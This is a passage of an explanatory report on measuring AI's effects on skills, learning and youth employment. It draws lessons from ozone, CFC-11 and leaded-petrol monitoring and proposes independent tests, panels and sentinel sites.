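In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge colonoscopy quality partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen have raised this rate in trials.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly use AI in colonoscopies perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. Reiss reported in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres then chose at random which colonoscopies would use it. Otherwise, the doctors might have switched the AI off for easy patients. The team compared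 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. If AI was responsible for all of it, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A comment published with the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

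Other things may have changed at the same time, which weakens the evidence against AI. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned against blaming AI alone. He noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Poland also had a large COVID-19 wave that winter, which may have changed who came for an examination. The mix of patients matters because those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma that younger patients had. The team adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but it could adjust only for recorded differences.

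Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as the trials indicate, the lower rate suggests that a change in patients or working conditions affected colonoscopies both with and without AI.

Data from a few centres that hadn't yet introduced AI would have helped to settle this. If their rates had also fallen that winter, AI would not have been the main cause. A longer baseline would have helped too, since three months is too short to show how much a centre's rate normally changes between autumn and winter.

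Later evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a "reassuring signal". Both findings could be right for different hospitals, because doctors may learn from the marks on the screen or come to rely on them, depending on how they use the system.

### Trials that give or withhold AI

A randomised trial creates its own comparison group by choosing at random who may use AI, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. This can work even if every participant uses AI at home, provided that some agree to go without it for a while.

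Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Some classes practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with only their books and notes. Then everyone sat an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but the pupils who had used it did 17% worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version improved practice scores by 127% and had no clear effect on exam scores.

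Adults show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found, in experiments with 1,222 people, that about ten minutes of AI help made people do worse on their own and give up more often.

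Most of these tests came within an hour or so of using AI. But Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Students who had been free to use ChatGPT scored about 11 percentage points lower.

AI can also improve learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. The trials suggest that people learn less when AI does the work for them, and that an AI tutor that makes them do the work can help, so they don't support a general claim that AI makes people worse at things.

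These results are the field's most convincing evidence of cause and effect, but they cover only minutes or weeks of use. A pupil who learns less in one lesson may catch up in the next. Nobody has randomly assigned people to five years with or without a chatbot, and few people would agree to take part.

Trials also get harder as people come to depend on AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a third of those told not to use AI used it anyway. If that happens in the main trial and everyone in the other group does use AI, a true gap of 15 points shrinks to 10:

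15 × (1 − ⅓) = 10

The trial would then need 2.25 times as many participants to detect the effect. METR, which compares how fast programmers work with and without AI, reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of its participants were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks left in the study were therefore the ones where people would miss AI least.

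Taking AI away from a habitual user also isn't quite the same as never having given it to them. A driver whose satnav breaks may do badly for a day because she is flustered, even if she would find her way well after a month of practice. A trial can separate this initial disruption from any lasting effect by testing people repeatedly after they stop using AI.

### Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges

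If a technology reaches some places before others, the later places can serve as a comparison group while they wait. Suppose that the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 20% to 23% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 18% to 19% over the same period at one that hasn't. (These figures are invented.) The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(23 − 20) − (19 − 18) = 2 percentage points

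The colleges may start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if their rates would have moved in parallel without Facebook. Researchers check this using several years of earlier data.

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its start dates at 775 American colleges to a student health survey that had begun years before. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly 22% of the effect other research had found for losing a job. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of students were above the threshold for serious symptoms, a shift of that size would raise the share to 11.6%.

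The design captures effects that a trial on individuals would miss. If a student feels worse because she sees on Facebook that everyone else is at parties, or because her friends now spend the evening online, the survey includes her whether or not she has an account.

The study is limited because the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed and nobody used it on a smartphone. The comparison also ended when the last colleges got access, so the study can't show the effects of twenty years of social media.

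This is partly why researchers still argue about social media. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, however, argues that the harm comes from a whole generation moving its social life online, which surveys comparing heavier and lighter users could not detect.

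Trials have only slightly narrowed the disagreement over social media's harms. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who left for one week. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations among 19,857 Facebook users and by 0.041 among 15,585 Instagram users. Sceptics take these small effects as evidence that social media does little harm. Haidt's supporters answer that someone who leaves alone still lives among people who stayed, and also loses touch with them.

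ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, which left researchers few groups without access to compare against. Italy blocked it for about four weeks in April 2023, too short a time to reveal a slow harm. But employers, schools and hospitals introduce AI tools at different times. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than before they first got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Any company whose AI service sometimes fails could run the same check, though the result might well be different for tasks that people hand over completely.

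### Counting the word "delves"

Chlorine monoxide helped trace ozone loss to CFCs because little else could have produced so much of it. AI-written text also has distinctive traces, such as unusually frequent use of certain words.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) adapts a method for estimating deaths from a pandemic. Statisticians predict how many people would have died in an ordinary year and subtract that from the actual number. The paper applies this method to words in more than 15 million abstracts, using the years up to 2022 to predict how often each word would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted.

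The pandemic had also produced excess words, but most were nouns, such as the name of the disease. The new ones were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, as we would expect if they came from a change in how people write.

The frequency of a word gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that AI helped to write:

share written with AI = (p − q) ÷ (a − q)

- p is the share of all abstracts that contain the word.
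- q is the share that would have contained it without AI.
- a is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it.

Suppose a word would appear in 2% of abstracts without AI, but it appears in 7%. If 30% of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word, AI helped with about 18% of all abstracts. Nobody knows the real percentage of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it, but it can't be more than 100%, so AI must have helped with at least 5% of all abstracts. By combining many words, Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

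The method can't reliably identify which abstracts were AI-assisted. In the example, two in every seven abstracts with the word would have contained it anyway. A rare word like "delves" is stronger evidence, but most AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it, and some people have always used it.

The trace can also fade once people know about it. Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts after people began pointing out its overuse in early 2024, presumably because researchers edited the word out. People may also pick up the vocabulary themselves. Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of ChatGPT were becoming more common in spoken talks on YouTube. If people who write without AI also start using these words more often, q is too low and the estimate too high.

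Even a perfect count would measure exposure, not harm. An AI-polished abstract may be clearer than the author's own, especially if English is the author's third language. The count doesn't show whether the paper is less accurate or whether the author can still write one without AI. Measuring chlorine monoxide alone wouldn't have shown that ozone was falling either, but the ER-2 measured both gases in the same air. An equivalent study would estimate AI use in each field or country and, for those same fields or countries, measure something people care about, such as how many errors reviewers find or how varied the research questions are.

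### Young workers in more and less exposed jobs

When everyone is exposed to some degree, researchers can compare people with high and low exposure. Three groups did this for young workers in 2026 and seem to have reached different conclusions.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks AI could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, and they had 89:

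1 − (89 ÷ 110) ≈ 19%

Older workers showed no such gap, which counts against several other explanations. A general slump in office work, for example, should have affected 45-year-olds too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses in the economy. Employers had mainly hired fewer beginners and had not dismissed more of them. The fall was also concentrated in jobs where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks.

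The weak point is that exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the size of the gap depended on what they adjusted for:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
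| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

With all three adjustments, the plausible range runs from a gap of about 19 points to a gap of 3 points in the other direction. Adjusting for education may not be right, though. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, then a high share of graduates partly explains why a job is exposed, and adjusting for it removes some of AI's own effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, leaving out the adjustment would mistakenly attribute the effects of that damage to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted results as two ends of a range and say that none of this proves AI is the cause.

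When the decline began also matters. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They argue that employment fell later as a delayed result of this hiring slowdown. This is a serious objection to attributing the early figures to AI, but it explains less as the gap between exposed and other jobs keeps widening. In the payroll data, exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to other jobs up to mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 or so points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, and by late 2022 exposed jobs were back at their relative position of 2018 and 2019. They have lost the other 17 or so since then.

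*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, covers people joining and leaving firms in France. The figures here come from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively, and total employment changed no differently at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

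Hiring can drop sharply while headcount barely moves. For example, a group of firms might have 1,000 young employees in exposed jobs, and normally hire 200 and lose 200 a year. If hiring and departures fell by the French percentages, 28% and 23%, the firms would hire 144 and lose 154. Headcount would fall by only 1%, to 990, but 56 fewer applicants would get jobs that year. A monitor that tracked only headcount would take years to detect the drop in hiring.

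*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49 (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). Mehdi and Frenette couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of COVID-19, rapid population changes, trade tensions with the United States or some combination. MoneySense reported that a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Head Topics reported that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving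 youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

| | United States | France | Canada (January study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29, compared with older groups |
| What they counted | Employees at firms that use ADP | Permanent hires and departures | Employment |
| Up to | June 2026 | March 2026 | December 2025 |
| Result | 19% gap between more and less exposed jobs | Hires down 28% compared with 7.5% | Growth regardless of exposure |

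The American and French results are more alike than they look, since both show fewer young people getting into exposed jobs, fewer leaving them, and no clear effect on total employment. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with them. Its age range starts at 15, so it mixes new graduates in offices with teenagers who stack shelves at weekends, which could hide a fall among the graduates. Canadian employers may also have used AI less, or population changes may have outweighed any effect of AI.

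The choice of data probably also explains some of the difference. ADP's payroll data overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the US economy. Over 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, where the plausible range included zero. Canada's figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI works differently there, since figures also vary this much between datasets within the United States.

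None of the three studies directly measures how much each worker uses AI. Exposure scores describe what AI could do in an occupation. In Canada, 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, compared with 16.3% in hotels and restaurants (Liang, 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*). Even in professional services, the industry with the highest use, about a third of workers had not used it at work. Exposure also overlaps with other changes, such as remote work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes the link in France between jobs that people can do from home and jobs that AI can do. If an employer stopped hiring beginners because they are hard to train by video call, the change would appear in these studies as an effect of AI.

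Comparing jobs by their exposure to AI can exaggerate a harm or hide it. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and AI leads 50 of the first group to become electricians instead of copywriters. Exposed jobs now have 950 young people and the others 1,050, a gap of 9.5%, although nobody is out of work. If AI instead reduced the number of young people in every occupation by 5%, the comparison would show no gap.

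### What has to be ready beforehand

The first three columns of evidence to disappear are earlier records, people who have never used AI, and places that don't have it yet. Each design depends on them to a different degree:

| Design | What researchers need before nearly everyone uses AI | What they can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Several years of unassisted results from the same people or sites, and some sites that adopt later | Compare assisted with unassisted work |
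| Randomised trial | A test of unaided skill, and participants willing to go without AI | Withhold AI briefly, or delay it for new users |
| Staggered arrival | Exact start dates, and the same survey at every site from before the first one | Use outages, bans and the arrival of new features |
| Distinctive trace | A large archive from before AI, and an outcome measured in the same places | Follow changes in the trace |
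| Degree of exposure | Exposure scores fixed in advance, and outcomes by age and occupation | Continue for as long as some people use AI much more than others |

Comparing firms that use generative AI with firms that don't is already getting harder. Two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using it at the start of 2026, according to a survey of some 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais, which leaves only a third for comparison. Researchers also need to use early data to score how exposed each job is to AI. If they score a job by how much people use AI in it today, a firm that turned to AI because it couldn't find young staff would make AI look like the cause of the shortage.

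Some baselines from before AI can still be recovered. Exam boards keep old scripts, and hospitals keep recordings of procedures from before they had AI. Examiners could mark scripts from 2019 and 2026 together, without knowing which year each came from, as long as pupils wrote both sets by hand in an exam hall. This would give a before-and-after comparison that isn't distorted by changes in marking standards. Exam boards that destroy old scripts after a few years would have to stop soon.

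## What would independent measurement of AI's effects require?

Ozone scientists have a baseline because governments planned it, whereas an exam board that still has its old scripts has one by luck. Countries began to standardise their ozone measurements in 1957, during a worldwide research programme called the International Geophysical Year. This was 17 years before Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone, so the observers had no particular harm in mind. The people who ran, paid for and published the measurements were also independent of the companies whose products were later in question.

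### How the ozone network works

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, coordinates the ozone-monitoring network. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) counts more than 50 Dobson instruments and 85 of the newer Brewer type in 55 countries. National weather services and other partners run the instruments. Balloons from about 50 sites measure how much ozone there is at each height. Satellites cover nearly the whole globe, but scientists check them against the ground stations because a slow fault in a satellite can look like a recovery in ozone.

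Ground instruments drift too, so operators regularly bring them together to compare them. A Brewer needs calibration every two years and a Dobson every five. In June 2025 teams measured side by side at a site in Spain. Others did the same in Japan in 2026, and WMO planned another campaign in Argentina. Small errors matter because the trend is small. If ozone is recovering by 1% a decade and a station's instrument drifts by 0.1% a year, its record will show either twice the true recovery or none, depending on the direction of the drift.

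The readings go to the World Ozone and Ultraviolet Radiation Data Centre in Canada, along with details of how each station made them. The centre succeeded the archive that published the Red Books, where NASA looked for Antarctic stations in 1984 and did not find Halley. Hundreds of scientists are also responsible for reviewing the results, and every four years they assess the state of the ozone layer for the countries in the Montreal Protocol. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

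Ozone measurements from 2025 and 2026 show why a long record is necessary. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), though the long-term recovery remains on track. Someone with data from only those two years would conclude that the ozone layer was collapsing.

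Funding is the network's weak point. Many calibration campaigns rely on a trust fund that countries contribute to voluntarily, and Japan has closed the regional centres that calibrated instruments and checked data quality for Asia and the south-west Pacific. In the United States, the president's proposed budget for 2026 would have eliminated all of NOAA's research laboratories, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2025). Congress refused, but the White House budget office then withheld $4.28 million that it had already approved for NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory. Half the laboratory's staff would have lost their jobs by 15 May, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump Administration Threatens NOAA—Again—as Extreme Weather Looms*. The office eventually released the money and the university withdrew its layoff notices, according to CU Boulder's *University statement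 on NOAA GML funding* (2026).

Satellites are also a worry. Salawitch and colleagues describe how much scientists have learned from two satellites that have each measured the stratosphere for about two decades, far longer than their designers intended. Readings missed in one year can't be taken later, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing.

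### A banned gas that fell too slowly

The same laboratory had already shown how useful such a network is. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, supplied about a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere in 2018. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop making it by 2010, and they reported that they had. Reported production was below 500 tonnes a year, compared with about 350,000 in the 1980s. Old foam still leaked CFC-11, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster each year as the foam's supply ran out.

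Instead, the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration fell by a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. NOAA's factsheet on the paper, *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), gives the expected rate for about that time as 1.1%. Because the concentration was still falling every year, anyone who checked only whether it was going down would have missed the slowdown.

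The atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, which makes it possible to calculate emissions:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount left in the air

The round figures below were chosen to match the published estimates. From 2002 to 2012, about 104,000 tonnes broke down in the atmosphere each year, but the amount left in the air fell by 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions were 54,000 tonnes a year. From 2014 to 2016, about 96,000 tonnes broke down each year and the amount left fell by 29,000, so emissions had risen to 67,000.

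A change in winds high in the atmosphere could also have slowed the decline. Montzka and colleagues estimated that it might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions, but two other observations suggested it was not the whole explanation. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which happened in their simulations only when emissions increased, since most industry is in the north. And from 2013, polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia contained extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases that had been arriving together since at least 2009. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as before, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

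NOAA's remote stations measured the global total well but were too far away to locate the source. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan that measure often enough to detect individual plumes of pollution. By working backwards through the winds, they traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The measurements could not identify the factories responsible. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* had reported on Chinese foam makers using the gas, and that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

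Emissions then fell, as NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) shows:

| Period | Global emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014 to 2018 (eastern China: to 2017) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each global figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes. Scientists know the changes between periods more precisely, because much of the error is the same in every period and cancels out. CIRES's *Emissions of a banned ozone-depleting gas are back on the decline* (2021) reports that two independent networks, NOAA's and AGAGE, detected the drop.

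The 2018 paper may not account for all of the decline, because production in eastern China seems to have started falling during 2017 and 2018, possibly before the paper appeared. Foam made with the illegal gas will leak for years, and nobody has found the source of the remaining extra emissions, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station nearby. The countries in the Montreal Protocol have been planning more regional stations since 2021. They also have to explain emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Dulguerov and colleagues report that measurements put 2023 emissions at about 14,200 tonnes, when known sources should have emitted 1,600 to 3,700.

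### Who measured lead?

Several independent networks monitored CFC-11, but leaded petrol had almost no independent monitoring for about forty years. In 1921 General Motors researchers discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the company later founded the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell it. After five workers at a Standard Oil plant died in 1924, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban and recommended further studies at public expense. The public funding did not come, and most of the research fell to Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati doctor who was Ethyl's medical adviser and whose laboratory depended on industry money.

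Kehoe found lead in people who handled leaded petrol, in people who did not, and in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. He concluded that lead in the body was normal and that workers were safe if their blood contained less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre. But his comparison groups had been exposed too. Americans who never touched leaded petrol took in lead from dust, paint and food, and the villagers used lead-glazed pottery.

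Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused "typical" with "natural", and that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Four years later, he and two colleagues published measurements from Greenland ice, which had preserved a baseline that nobody had thought to collect. Snow that fell in 1965 contained at least 200 times as much lead as snow from 800 BC, and the steepest rise came after 1940.

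In 1980 Settle and Patterson reported that canned tuna contained about 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead. Other laboratories had missed this for decades because lead from their own rooms and equipment contaminated their samples of fresh fish and made fresh and canned fish look much more alike.

Better evidence about people came from a government health survey that was not designed to assess the effects of petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, it measured lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 Americans. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average had dropped by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The drop closely followed a fall in the amount of lead sold in petrol as new cars came to need unleaded fuel. The government had been considering looser limits on leaded petrol but tightened them instead, partly because of the survey. By 1988 to 1991, the average blood lead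 level was 2.8 micrograms per decilitre.

Kehoe's mistake could happen again with AI. If a publisher adjusts a reading test every ten years to keep the average score at 100, it will report normal scores no matter how much the whole population's reading has declined. Schools could also come to treat pupils' unaided writing in 2030 as normal, even though few of those pupils will have learned to write without a chatbot.

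Industry can help fund reliable research if it does not control the work. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets its core funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and chooses its studies independently of them. When critics from industry attacked two major studies linking air pollution to deaths, the institute arranged a reanalysis, which confirmed the main results in 2000. AI companies and governments could fund a similar body. It would need contracts long enough for its funding to continue after an unwelcome finding, and a second body with different funders would still be a useful addition.

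### An effect with no single unit

AI's effects are harder to measure than the loss of ozone. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, which mean the same thing in Halley and Tokyo, and meant the same in 1957. CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, is even easier to monitor, because it has no significant natural source and spreads around the world within a few years, so a dozen stations can represent the entire atmosphere. Writing skill, loneliness and the variety of people's ideas have no physical unit, and testing pupils in Leeds reveals little about pupils in Lagos. People also disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether it matters that a child can't do long division by hand.

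There are good reasons not to reduce AI's effects to a single index, but they don't rule out measuring those effects separately. Climate scientists agreed on a list of more than 50 essential climate variables, including ozone, sea level and soil moisture, and they measure each in its own way. Governments publish a monthly unemployment figure even though economists have spent decades arguing about what unemployment means. The figure is useful because its definition is public and rarely changes.

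The disagreement over values is easier to handle if the people measuring AI's effects don't have to settle it. They could report, for example, that the share of 14-year-olds who can do long division unaided has fallen from 70% to 55%, and let parents, teachers and ministers debate whether it matters. The hardest part of the objection is that the value of a skill can change. If employers come to value checking an AI's draft more than writing one, a fixed writing test will show a decline while people become better at their jobs. A programme would therefore have to test both writing and checking, and report the results even when they move in opposite directions.

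### A possible set of measures

Four kinds of measurement would cover much of the ground, because each is strong where another is weak.

| Measure | Who takes part | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests of unassisted skill | A new random sample each year | Skills that fade or never develop | People may not try hard |
| Long-running panel | The same people for decades | Whether AI use or the problem came first | People drop out |
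| Sentinel schools and clinics | A few dozen sites that report often | Changes soon after a new tool arrives | The sites may not be typical |
| Open-ended interviews | Several hundred people a year | Effects that nobody put on a list | They cannot give precise rates |

The tests should change as little as possible. One model is the United States' long-term trend assessment, which has used similar reading tests for children aged 9, 13 and 17 since 1971. When officials revised the tests in 2004, they gave the old and new versions side by side to link the results. But 17-year-olds last took the tests in 2012, and in early 2025 the Education Department cancelled their next round, which would have been their first since ChatGPT appeared.

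Tests of unassisted skill also require a supervised room without phones, so they cost more than an online survey. Two organisations should each write a test and recruit a sample, then have a few thousand people take both tests, much as the Dobson operators take their instruments to one site to compare them. If one test then drifts, comparing the results will reveal it.

The cheapest way to set up a panel is to build on an existing one. Understanding Society has followed people in British households since 2009, so it has more than a decade of data on health, work and friendships from before ChatGPT. If it added a few questions about AI, researchers could compare later changes with that baseline. Self-reported use is unreliable, but panel members could supply better figures. People in the EU and Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. With their consent, software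 on their own computers could count the hours and topics in their chat history and send researchers only the totals, so no one else would read the conversations. Some people will still refuse, and those with the most troubling conversations may be the most likely to refuse.

Sentinel sites agree to report the same things, often and for a long time. Family doctors at selected practices in England have reported flu-like illness this way for decades. A sentinel clinic could ask every adult patient two questions about chatbot use, whatever the reason for the visit, and keep the answers with the medical record. The records would then link chatbot use to health outcomes, as Kaiser's records did for rofecoxib. A sentinel school could give a short handwritten test each term and record the date each AI tool arrived. If it already planned to buy a tool, it could choose by lot which classes would start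 using it a term later.

Monitoring should include some sites chosen at random and others chosen because they use AI unusually heavily. The CFC-11 networks similarly combined remote stations, which measured the global total, with stations close to the source, which located it. An effect should appear first at the heavy-use sites, and the random sites would show how far it had spread. Schools that volunteer are likely to be better organised than most, so the random sites would need enough support for busy ones to take part.

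All three of these measures depend on someone having guessed what to ask. Interviews can start with an open question, such as what a person does differently from five years ago, and mention AI only at the end. If an effect touches 1% of people, the chance that at least one of 300 randomly chosen interviewees has experienced it is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average three would have it, though they might not mention it. The University of Sussex already has something close to a baseline. Since 1981, its Mass Observation Project has asked volunteers around Britain to write freely about their everyday lives. AI could make new interviews much cheaper. In late 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. But people may be less candid about depending on a chatbot when the interviewer is a chatbot from the same company, so human interviewers should repeat some of the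 conversations.

The skill tests are meant to detect effects that people can't perceive in themselves and so wouldn't report in interviews. If several interviewees describe the same effect, the next year's panel can include a fixed question about it.

### What existing programmes measure

Stein and colleagues propose that governments also collect evidence on how people use AI. Governments would request figures from companies, including the number of users, use by industry and region, what people use an application for, and how many minutes a month a model is unavailable. Researchers who use outages to test people's skill without AI need a public record of those outages.

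Governments can ask AI companies for usage data or require them to provide it. Voluntary sharing is quick, but the most cooperative companies will supply the most data, and they may not be typical. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to hand over data. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) notes that the office regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes the results for economic research. A similar arrangement for AI could produce monthly figures on use by region and industry without anyone in government reading users' conversations.

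These figures would measure exposure well but would barely measure harm. Stein and colleagues know this and suggest combining the figures with surveys and economic statistics. Their proposal doesn't specify who would test people's skills or follow them for ten years, so it complements the panels and sentinel sites but can't replace them.

In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed the field for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. They checked whether companies shared data on use, supported research on effects on society, reported incidents and policy violations, and shared users' feedback. Companies collected some of this information but generally didn't share it. Anthropic's published studies of Claude's use were an early exception. Outside groups had done most of the research on AI's effects on jobs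 and the environment. The review describes "finger-pointing" among companies that build models, companies that build applications and others, who each treat documenting these effects as someone else's job. It recommends that governments and companies fund independent research, and that policymakers consider requirements where business interests conflict with society's.

Government institutes have started to study people directly. Britain's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Its researchers also ran a trial with about 2,300 people. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their wellbeing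 was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

This is useful work by people who don't depend on AI companies for their salaries. The survey used a sample designed to represent the population, so it includes people who never use a chatbot, unlike a company's logs. But one survey covers only one point in time, and three weeks is short. To become a baseline, the survey would have to ask the same questions every year, through changes of government and after interest in the subject fades. The institute also relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of its other work, which is a reason to give long-term measurement to a statistics office or a university.

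### What the law lets outsiders see

European law comes closest to giving researchers a right to company data, but its three main provisions serve different purposes.

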